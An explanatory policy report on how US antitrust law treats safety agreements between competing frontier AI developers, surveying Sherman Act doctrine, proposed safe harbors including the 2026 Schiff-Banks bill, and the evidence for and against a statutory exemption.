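# Designing a statutory antitrust safe harbor for AI safety agreements

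## How antitrust law treats safety agreements between competing AI developers

An antitrust safe harbor is a set of conditions under which a firm's conduct is exempt from antitrust law or treated more leniently under it. Antitrust law protects competition, chiefly by forbidding rivals to agree on prices, divide up customers or restrict supply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are rivals, but they have begun to cooperate on the dangers of their products. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives two examples. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, share information under a voluntary arrangement, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic went further in 2026, writing that it would expect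 to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines this proposal.

An AI safety agreement is an arrangement between competing developers to reduce a risk from AI. Some carry little legal risk, while others resemble the conduct that antitrust law punishes most severely. Anyone drafting a statute to protect these agreements has to know what separates the two kinds and who could sue.

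### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The central provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes illegal every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade among the states or with foreign nations. Courts read it as a ban on unreasonable restraints only, because a literal reading would outlaw ordinary business. Every contract restrains someone. For example, a factory that has promised its output to one buyer cannot sell it to another. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that the section "cannot mean what it says". Courts have two ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

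Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Supreme Court traced the rule to an English case of 1711 about a man who sold his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer. The promise was lawful because it ran for a limited time, covered only the bakery's area, and made businesses easier to sell. Courts consider only effects on competition, so a defendant cannot justify an agreement on other grounds, however sensible.

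The harsher per se rule applies to agreements between competitors that are so plainly harmful that a court condemns them without studying the industry or hearing the defendant's reasons. Price-fixing is the standard case, and courts ordinarily treat agreements to divide markets or restrict output the same way. Courts also use a "quick look," a shortened inquiry that falls between the two tests, for arrangements whose harm is obvious to anyone with a basic knowledge of economics.

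Both tests apply only if there is an agreement. A developer that decides on its own to hold back a dangerous model does not violate section 1, even if its rivals then make the same choice. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat parallel conduct alone as a conspiracy.

### Who can bring a case

Four kinds of plaintiff can enforce these rules. The Department of Justice can bring civil cases, and only it can prosecute crimes under the federal statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings civil cases and has its own statute against "unfair methods of competition". State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' antitrust laws. Private parties can sue under section 4 of the Clayton Act, as Mondaq's *Cartels Laws and Regulations 2023* notes, and those who win recover three times their proven loss (treble damages).

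Private plaintiffs matter most for the design of a safe harbor because they bring most antitrust suits. The likely plaintiffs in a suit over an AI safety agreement would be business customers that paid more or waited longer for a model, or smaller developers that a common standard kept out of the market.

Criminal exposure is narrower in practice than the Sherman Act allows. Every violation of the Act is a felony, with a maximum fine of $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Statutes*, an archived chapter of its manual for prosecutors. The current chapter, *Prior Approvals*, states that the Department generally reserves prosecution under section 1 for per se violations such as price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation. The examples do not include joint limits on output, but the list is illustrative, so a developer's lawyer could not treat the omission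 as permission.

### Four kinds of safety agreement

The mildest kind of safety agreement is an exchange of technical information about risks. One developer might tell its competitors about an attack that defeats a model's safeguards, or about an accident during testing. Antitrust law could reach this under the theory of information exchange, which holds that competitors who know one another's plans can coordinate without ever agreeing to. The sensitive information is future prices, product strategies and customer data. A description of a software flaw need not include any of these, but a report of an unreleased model's new capability and planned sale date could reveal product strategy. The legal risk therefore depends mostly on what the developers share, and Felstead thinks that sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious concern.

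Joint testing and research involve closer cooperation. Developers may attack each other's models to find weaknesses, pool computing power for safety work, or build a model together to use in evaluations. Information exchange remains a concern because a rival with access to an unreleased model can infer a lot about its owner's plans. The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic avoided much of this problem by using public models, but that meant the exercise could test them only after release.

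A safety agreement can also be challenged as market allocation. Suppose two laboratories, to avoid duplicating work, agree that one will work only on business applications and the other only on consumer products. They have split a market, and a court would probably apply the per se rule even if the division of labor was sensible. The laboratories also may not protect their safety budgets by agreeing not to sell their safest models below a certain price, because that is price-fixing. Testing and research agreements without such terms would normally come under the rule of reason, and a statute on joint research already guarantees that treatment for many research contracts.

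Common standards for safeguards carry more antitrust risk because a standard has to exclude something. If developers agree not to release models without certain protections, they have jointly refused to supply such models. The agreement could be challenged as a group boycott, which is a joint refusal by competitors to deal with someone or to make a certain product. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper on professional standards as a route to lawful agreement, acknowledges that such boycotts are usually illegal per se. But it says a lawyer could respectably argue that a rule against building unsafe AI might qualify for the more lenient rule of reason if a professional body issued it, it did not directly affect price or output, and it corrected a market failure, such as buyers' inability to judge what experts sell them. The paper does not predict that this argument would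 win. The condition about output looks the hardest to meet, since a rule that keeps unsafe models off the market reduces the number of models on sale.

A footnote in the 1978 decision gives standards somewhat stronger legal support. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that courts had upheld marketing restraints related to product safety, provided that they had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to the seller's main purpose of protecting the public from harm or itself from liability. A requirement to test models for a known hazard and publish the results might fit that description, but requiring developers to withhold any model that fails is much closer to the fourth kind of agreement.

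That fourth kind is coordinated delay, in which developers agree to postpone or limit the training, testing, release or use of models. Such an agreement is, in form, an output restriction. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court called restrictions on price and output the "paradigmatic examples" of what the Sherman Act prohibits and said the law ordinarily condemns them per se.

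How much risk a delay carries depends on its construction. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others. The others then stop work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and put precautions in place. Felstead assesses four versions:

- If each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk.
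- If the developers sign a contract to pause, they risk per se condemnation.
- If each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, which tests all their models and tells everyone when to stop, the position is more defensible. One firm's failed test still suppresses another firm's output, however.
- If a law or regulation requires the pause, firms that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

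The terms that would make a pause work also make it easier to challenge under antitrust law. Developers are unlikely to stop unless they can verify that their competitors have stopped too, and they will want notice of failed tests and penalties for breaking the agreement. As Felstead points out, each of these terms helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what it requires.

Some agreements fall into more than one category. In an essay of September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to development. The law firm Holland & Knight describes one form this could take, a set of capability checkpoints under which a model that can break into software on its own at a certain rate would need specified certifications before further development or release. Such a checkpoint is written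 as a standard, but it also delays any developer whose model has reached it without the certifications. The firm also warns that the form of an agreement matters to courts, which would view joint investment in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, more favorably than a promise to slow down together.

### Why a good motive may not help

Developers facing an antitrust suit would naturally point to the danger they had tried to prevent, as the engineers did in the 1978 case. Their society's code of ethics forbade members to submit competitive bids, so clients had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before discussing fees. The society argued that price competition would push engineers toward cheap and careless work, which would endanger the public. The trial court made no finding on whether this was true, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that none was necessary,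 because the argument was "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

The Court reasoned that Congress had already judged that competition produces better goods as well as cheaper ones, and that a court applying the rule of reason may not reopen that judgment for a particular industry. It noted that cars, drugs, foods and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". In the Court's view, an industry that believes it is special should ask Congress for an exemption. Congress had already exempted farm cooperatives and insurance, among others.

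The society also pointed to a federal law that required the government to hire engineers by a method much like its own. This argument failed too, because one buyer's decision not to shop on price does not entitle sellers to make that decision for every buyer. By the same logic, official support for caution in AI would not by itself make a private agreement lawful.

In 1984, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the National Collegiate Athletic Association's (NCAA) limits on how many football games its member colleges could show on television. The Court declined to apply the per se rule, even though the plan fixed prices and restricted output. It reasoned that some restraints were essential to the product, because teams cannot sell a contest at all unless they agree on rules. The Court then considered the NCAA's justifications and rejected them. The trial court had found that many more games would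 be shown in a free market, and the Supreme Court added that good motives do not save an anticompetitive practice.

AI developers would have trouble using the sports exception, since any of them can build and sell a model without the others' consent. The industry's novelty would not count for much either. Felstead lists judges' lack of experience with an arrangement among the reasons for avoiding the per se rule, but the Court said in the NCAA case that its decision did not rest on that ground. It added in a footnote that restrictions on price and output are generally suspect enough to fall under the per se rule, whatever the industry's special features.

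Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient toward AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. The 1978 opinion is weaker here because it relied on buyers to secure safety, along with price and quality, by choosing among offers, and buyers have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court expressly mentioned harm to the public at large. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed with the result but wanted to leave more room for professional ethics rules. Their position is some evidence that courts could relax the doctrine, but not enough for several companies to rely on when making an agreement.

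### Exemption, guidance and enforcement discretion

The government can reassure developers in three ways, which differ in whom they bind. A statutory exemption changes the law that courts apply, so it can defeat a suit from any plaintiff. Its reach depends on its wording. An exemption that covered only federal law would leave state-law claims open, whereas the joint research statute extends its rule-of-reason guarantee to state laws that resemble the federal ones.

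Agency guidance describes how the Department of Justice and the FTC intend to apply existing law. In 2000 they issued joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. The agencies could still judge each case on its facts, and they withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. On request, the Department also issues business review letters stating whether it intends to challenge a particular proposed arrangement, but neither these letters nor agency guidelines prevent private suits.

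A decision not to prosecute is even weaker, because it leaves the law unchanged and an agency may decide differently later, particularly under a new administration.

| | Department of Justice and FTC | State attorneys general | Private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory exemption | Cannot win a case that the exemption covers | The same, but state-law claims survive unless the statute reaches them | The same as for state attorneys general |
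| Agency guidance | Usually follow it, but can revise or withdraw it | Free to sue | Free to sue |
| Decision not to prosecute | The agency that made it can change its mind | Free to sue | Free to sue |

Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and he mentioned "waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote. Without a statute, a waiver from the Department of Justice would only be a promise that the Department itself would not sue, and customers could still sue for treble damages.

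## What has been proposed for AI, from early papers to the 2026 bill

The idea of protecting AI safety agreements from antitrust law is only a few years old. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, concerned claims about AI systems that outsiders can verify. One of its recommendations was that developers share more information about accidents, which would mean more contact between competitors. In April 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, included a narrow antitrust safe harbor for collaboration on AI safety and security among his twelve tentative ideas for U.S. policy.

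Anthropic asked for less in a 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency. It asked regulators to explain what safety coordination existing law already allows. Felstead quotes this request in his 2025 paper, then collects the ways Congress and the agencies could respond.

### Reforms modeled on existing law

Felstead's first option is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and extended in 1993 and 2004. The act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason, and it lets those ventures limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. Felstead thinks it would already cover much joint safety work, such as designing tests together or exchanging technical benchmarks for model robustness. But the guarantee applies only when the parties to a joint venture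 are making or performing a contract, so informal communication between researchers may fall outside it.

The act also does not cover agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product. Felstead reads this exclusion as applying to a pause in development, and he would add an exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk. Developers would have to agree on these restrictions through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process, and only in response to specific triggers such as a newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous capability. This change would exempt a pause from the per se rule, but it would not make the pause lawful, because safety does not count as a benefit under the rule of reason.

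His other legislative model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats, or help one another against them, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, a shorter article for the website Lawfare, Felstead (2026) suggested that Congress either add an AI exemption to that act or pass a separate law like it. He saw some merit in the argument that the act already covers some research sharing between AI developers, but thought it prudent for Congress to say so expressly.

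The Law Reform Institute, which drafts legislation, had already begun work on a separate law of this kind. Felstead quotes a version dated 30 May 2025, titled the "Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act". Its central provision copies the operative words of the 2015 cybersecurity act but replaces cyber threats with "frontier model risk". Companies could exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate such a risk. The Department of Justice and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead thought the proposal had considerable merit. However, the provision he quotes does not mention agreements to delay a model, the kind that most needs a statute.

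The remaining options in Felstead's Lawfare article need no new law. The agencies could restore and update their withdrawn guidelines on collaboration between competitors, adding explicit safe harbors for AI safety research. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against withdrawing the guidelines as a commissioner, and Felstead took this as a sign that the agency might be willing to replace them. Developers could also request a business review letter for a particular project, although Felstead considered this more onerous.

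The agencies opened a joint public inquiry on new guidelines in 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market policy group, asked for guidance on AI safety and security in its May comment. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) lists similar requests from the research organization RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Law Reform Institute and scholars at two other policy institutes. In April, the Trump administration also promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs to reproduce its capabilities. When the Just Security article appeared on 4 August, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security risks.

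Felstead returned to the subject in June 2026, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause. This time he said the cleanest solution would be a different kind of statute, one requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a specified capability threshold. Such a law would make an exemption for the pause unnecessary, but he thought it was the least likely solution in the near term.

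### From the June 2026 amendment to the bill

Members of Congress followed the 2015 cybersecurity act instead. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, submitted a proposal to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the House floor. The proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), is dated 18 June and carries the heading "Collaboration on frontier model risks", almost the same title as the Law Reform Institute's draft. It added the conditions that companies act in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose, and that they prove this in court.

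The June 2026 amendment also protected exchanges of information or assistance meant to coordinate a delay or other limit on AI, provided that the companies first notified the Attorney General and the FTC. Either could seek an injunction, and the exemption would no longer apply if either determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

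On 13 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, submitted a Senate version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The text in the *Congressional Record* (2026) is close to Latta's, but it has a new heading about "adversarial threats" and requires notice only to the Attorney General.

Ten days later, on 23 July, Schiff and Banks introduced a stand-alone bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105). Latta and Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced its House companion (H.R. 9914) the same day. AIP's FYI (2026), the policy news service of the American Institute of Physics, lists one cosponsor, a Republican, for the Senate bill and five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House bill.

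The 2026 bill differs from the two amendments in a few ways that matter to a drafter:

- It protects agreements to delay or limit AI, whereas the amendments protected only the exchange of information or assistance to coordinate a delay.
- It puts theft and misuse of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran first in its list of covered risks and adds distillation to that item. The amendments put weapons first and mentioned distillation only under unauthorized access.
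- It no longer counts a threat to "national economic security" among the effects that make a disruption of critical infrastructure a covered risk.
- It covers AI that improves itself or other AI only when this creates a "substantial" risk of one of the other listed harms. The amendments required a "reasonable" risk.

The bill also drops the FTC's role in the June 2026 amendment. Only the Attorney General can seek an injunction, and an official's determination no longer removes the exemption. Instead, a court decides whether the companies have proved their defense or whether the government has shown that their conduct would probably make the covered risks worse overall.

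The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Sen. Banks's office cites reports that Chinese actors used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract millions of interactions from American AI systems. In *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), Sen. Schiff's office argues that developers notice such attacks first but hesitate to work together on a response. It adds that current law protects sharing information about cyber threats but has no equivalent for threats to AI.

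The bill would let competitors agree to hold back their models, which is its largest departure from the 2015 cybersecurity act. A reader of the press release could easily miss this, because the release mentions sharing threat information, coordinating defensive measures and responding to a loss of control over advanced systems, but leaves coordinated delay out of its list of key provisions.

The Just Security article discusses this provision more openly. Its authors developed the Law Reform Institute's proposal and gave the sponsors' offices input on the bill, so the article is a good guide to the drafters' intentions, but not a neutral one. It describes two uses for a coordinated delay. Developers could agree to release new models only to trusted partners at first, because a foreign laboratory would need only one widely available model to distill. They could also agree to give the government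 more time to examine models before release than the 30 days requested in a recent executive order. A company that did this alone might fall behind its rivals.

The supporters quoted in the release range from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy institute, to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI risk. Google is the only large AI developer among them. In its statement, Google welcomes the chance to share threat intelligence and work on standards and benchmarks, and does not mention delay either. The list contains no critics because it comes from the sponsors.

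### The defense bill and the requests of autumn 2026

Most bills never reach a vote, so sponsors often try to attach their text to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The Schiff-Banks amendment was such an attempt. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which left it available for later debate without adopting it. That debate did not begin on schedule because a motion to take up the defense bill failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206.

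Senators seem to have made more progress in private. On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, on the news site Semafor, that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. "Secured" more likely refers to a deal among negotiators than to a vote, since the Senate had not started debating the defense bill by late July. The headline uses only the word "sought", which suggests that the exemption was no longer assured by September. The exemption was probably the Schiff-Banks text or something close to it, since pictures of both senators accompany the article.

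By then Amodei had requested antitrust waivers in his September essay. The sponsors had emphasized defense against foreign theft, but he also wanted developers to limit their own work. The 2026 bill could protect part of his plan because it covers agreements to limit training or release. But the exclusive purpose of each agreement would have to be addressing a covered risk, and a general wish for more time might not qualify.

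The industry's requests broadened in the following weeks. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown of development, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, an article of 7 October for the legal news service Law360. Judging by the headline, the administration suspected the companies of trying to protect themselves from competition. That response is hard to reconcile with the promise in April to help companies coordinate, unless the administration accepts cooperation against foreign distillation but objects to a slowdown. The 2026 bill covers both, so its delay provision could be the harder of the two to pass.

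Other members of Congress took up distillation separately. On 22 October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a bill that would involve the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency. The bill would produce federal guidance on distillation and bring companies together on defensive cybersecurity. Developers could learn from such guidance what to look for, but it would not protect them from an antitrust suit over what they did together.

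Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the 2026 bill does not pass before the new Congress takes over in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The change of majority need not end it, because it has sponsors from both parties. Its last recorded status is from late August, when the legislative tracker PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* page still listed S. 5105 as introduced, an early stage.

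The defense bill offered a faster route, but it too was unfinished. In mid-November the House and Senate still had to negotiate and pass a common text, and they disagreed most about total defense spending, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* article reports that Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, expected the defense bill and the spending legislation to be settled together. On 1 December, when Lau and colleagues were still describing a push to add export controls on AI chips to the year-end bill, the fate of the defense bill's antitrust exemption was unresolved.

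### Provisions of the 2026 bill

The table follows the text that Schiff and Banks introduced in the Senate. An affirmative defense, as in section 3(c), is one that the defendant must raise and prove.

| Section | Subject | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 2(1) | Antitrust laws | Adopts the definition in the 2015 cybersecurity act |
| 2(5) | Covered purpose | Protecting against, identifying, evaluating, testing, analyzing, preventing, investigating or mitigating a covered risk |
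| 2(6) | Covered risks | Theft or misuse by a listed foreign nation; weapons; disruption of critical infrastructure; loss of oversight or control; autonomous improvement of AI; vulnerability to unauthorized access |
| 2(7) | Exclusive purpose | No more than an insubstantial part of the action may serve another purpose |
| 3(a)(1) | Information and assistance | Two or more non-federal entities may exchange them in good faith for the exclusive purpose of addressing a covered risk |
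| 3(a)(2) | Coordinated delay | Such entities may agree to delay or limit AI for the exclusive purpose of reducing covered risks, after written notice to the head of the Antitrust Division |
| 3(b) | Recipients | Must use what they receive for a covered purpose and have reasonable internal controls on other uses |
| 3(c) | Affirmative defense | The entity claiming the exemption must prove good faith and exclusive purpose by a preponderance of the evidence |
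| 3(d)(1) | Excluded conduct | Section 3(a)(1) does not permit price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information |
| 3(d)(2) | Private suits | Remain available for violations that the bill does not exempt |
| 3(e) | Confidentiality | The government must withhold notices from the public and may use them only for section 4 |
| 4(a) | Injunctions | The Attorney General may ask a court to prohibit an action that violates the antitrust laws |
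| 4(b) | Limits of the exemption | It does not block an injunction if the entities fail to prove their defense, or if the Attorney General shows that their actions are reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall |
| None | Expiry | The bill sets no end date |

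## Deciding whether a statute is needed

A statute makes sense only if antitrust law is keeping developers from useful cooperation and the agencies cannot solve the problem with their existing powers.

### Evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation

The most specific evidence comes from Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In remarks quoted by Just Security, he told Congress in 2026 that the members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all because of antitrust concerns. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), prepared for a House hearing on 4 June, contains his request for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control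 law. He added that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

Meserole has a stake in the question, because the companies that would gain from more legal freedom support the Forum. But he spoke on the record about discussions he was in a position to know about, and a news report supports part of his account. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. The members had evidently found a way to talk about detection, but an outsider cannot check why they went no further.

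The developers' own statements are more general. Anthropic requested guidance, in June 2023 according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, to "mitigate legal uncertainty". Felstead quotes the company as later saying that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Both statements are public, but Anthropic has an interest in the answer, and neither includes an example of a project that antitrust law stopped.

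Accounts of cautious in-house lawyers are even harder to verify. According to Just Security, employees of some leading developers often say in off-the-record meetings that their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason for the lack of cooperation. The article also quotes a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, predicted that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would block most contact between ordinary employees of rival companies. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models a year later are at least a partial exception. Felstead suggests that the two companies may have used only public models because they feared regulators, but he cites no one involved.

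Still, a company lawyer might advise against a meeting even without expecting the company to lose in court. A federal investigation of business conduct has no strict timetable and can last for years, according to the French technology site Clubic. The companies might have to hand over millions of pages and send executives to testify, even if the government found nothing wrong. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, gave lawyers some reason to worry. He said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but also wanted to make sure companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

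Evidence from cybersecurity is more independent. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the FTC wrote that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because their advisers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies had no interest in exaggerating the problem, since companies feared the agencies' own enforcement. But this evidence is twelve years old and does not concern AI, and the agencies did not say how many companies had held back.

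The American Antitrust Institute, which favors strong enforcement, doubts that deterrence of this kind is common. The 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors warned that antitrust enforcement might discourage beneficial projects, and Felstead relies on that warning. *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) calls it unsubstantiated, pointing out that competitors collaborate throughout the economy and the agencies rarely sue them. The institute also argues that neither the government nor a company's trading partners have a reason to challenge a project that gives them cheaper or better products.

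This last argument applies well to joint testing, which customers should welcome. It is weaker for coordinated delay. Customers would have a reason to sue, because they would wait longer for a model while most of the benefit went to the public.

Antitrust law is also only one possible explanation for why developers have not cooperated. The Just Security article acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may contribute. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead attributes this to mutual distrust, since no developer could be confident that the others would stop. An antitrust exemption would not make developers want a binding agreement, though it would let them make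 one.

### Cooperation under current law

Developers already cooperate a good deal. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have joined its information-sharing agreement, which covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. Meserole notes that the agreement extends beyond cyberattacks to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Forum has also allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations.

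Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on 15 September 2026 that his company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared this to safety work in the airline industry, as Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports. According to Business Today, Lehane also said that the three companies could work together on safety without the limited waiver that Anthropic had proposed. His statement deserves weight because OpenAI would benefit from a waiver. But he was talking about safety work in general, so his remark does not establish that the companies could agree to slow down.

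Cooperation among the largest companies also leaves out much of the industry. Just Security notes that the Forum's members include neither SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nor any startups. A startup has less money for legal advice, so it may avoid an exchange that a larger rival would accept.

Several officials have argued that existing law is sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said in September that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". He added that AI companies do not have to coordinate to make safe products. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC in the same period, said existing laws were enough to deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Her point was that the government can act against unsafe AI directly, which does not settle whether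 competitors may lawfully act together. A legal analysis on Mondaq collects these statements.

Trump administration officials have also been skeptical. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who currently runs the Antitrust Division, suggested on 17 September that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety. He offered to meet any leading developer with a concern and said none had asked for a meeting. Anthropic had first raised the issue three years earlier, so the lack of requests casts some doubt on how badly developers wanted clarity before that date. Koenig reported that by early October AI companies had approached federal regulators as well as Congress. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, had already said he would be deeply skeptical of an exemption.

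Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to hold safety talks without one in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also finds more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

These assurances are narrower than they seem. None of the officials said competitors may agree to delay a model. Kanter distinguishes sharing threat information from an exemption that might protect a cartel, and the term "legitimate" collaboration does not specify which agreements qualify. The agencies, then led by Kanter and Khan, also withdrew the collaboration guidelines in December 2024, which left developers with less official text to rely on.

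### The ancillary restraints argument

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, has made a bolder case for existing law. According to Clubic, he argued on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent catastrophic risks increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them.

Under this doctrine, a restriction between competitors can be lawful if it is secondary to a legitimate joint project, reasonably necessary to it, and proportionate. For example, chemical companies that run a joint venture may sometimes need to agree on the terms on which they buy a product, but the same agreement would be illegal per se without a genuine collaboration (Mondaq, *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry*).

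The ancillary restraints doctrine could help AI developers defend restrictions that are part of a larger safety project. If two companies agree to test each other's unreleased models and to hold each release until the tests finish, a court might treat the wait as ancillary because it is limited and serves the testing. But if the companies only agree to stop training for six months, the pause isn't ancillary because it is the whole agreement.

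John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the developers have put themselves in a difficult position by presenting a slowdown as their goal. In his view, they could have emphasized joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence. He also notes that antitrust economists first ask whether an agreement reduces output. Changing the emphasis would therefore help only if the developers also changed the agreement.

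### The Chamber of Commerce panel

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about the hardest case, in which competing AI firms agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most respondents opposed an exemption but saw value in agency guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which quotes seven anonymous answers.

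Two of the seven respondents rejected any special treatment. One preferred direct regulation of AI. The other thought a standards organization could deal with safety under current law, but accepted that the lack of an exemption might deter some beneficial conduct. Four wanted guidance but no exemption. The last thought explicit coordination required an exemption or guidance, but didn't choose between them.

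The respondents who favored guidance gave different reasons. One distrusted safety claims because industries have often used them to justify anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that Congress could write a coherent exemption for every situation. A third argued that guidance is easier to amend or withdraw when technology changes. For developers, that flexibility is also a weakness, since an agreement may outlast the guidance it relies on.

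The panel is useful evidence of expert opinion because the Chamber says it chose people from across the political spectrum. But seven short, anonymous answers are a small sample, and none of those quoted discusses suits by customers or states. The respondent who favored flexibility also raised a problem for the others. Agencies that weigh safety against lost competition may be doing what the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out in the engineers' case. If so, a court might refuse to honor guidance that promised lenient treatment for a slowdown.

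### Review letters and advisory opinions

The agencies have four tools that need no new law. Two of them apply to a particular plan. Before acting, a company can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Either suits a project that companies can describe in advance, such as a testing program with named participants and rules about who sees the results.

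Just Security objects that both procedures often take months. This is too slow for a researcher who has just found a flaw that probably also affects a rival's model. One of the Chamber's respondents also asked for "prompt (!)" answers. However, the agencies could reduce the delay themselves by giving AI safety requests priority. Companies could also submit a standing procedure for reporting flaws, so that one answer would cover many later exchanges.

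### The 2014 cybersecurity statement

The other two tools are general statements of policy, which companies can use without applying. In 2014, the Department and the FTC issued a joint statement on sharing information about cyber threats. The agencies wrote that they did not believe antitrust was, or should be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that such information is usually very technical and differs from prices, output and business plans, so sharing it is highly unlikely to reduce competition. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes the statement at length and recommends something similar for AI.

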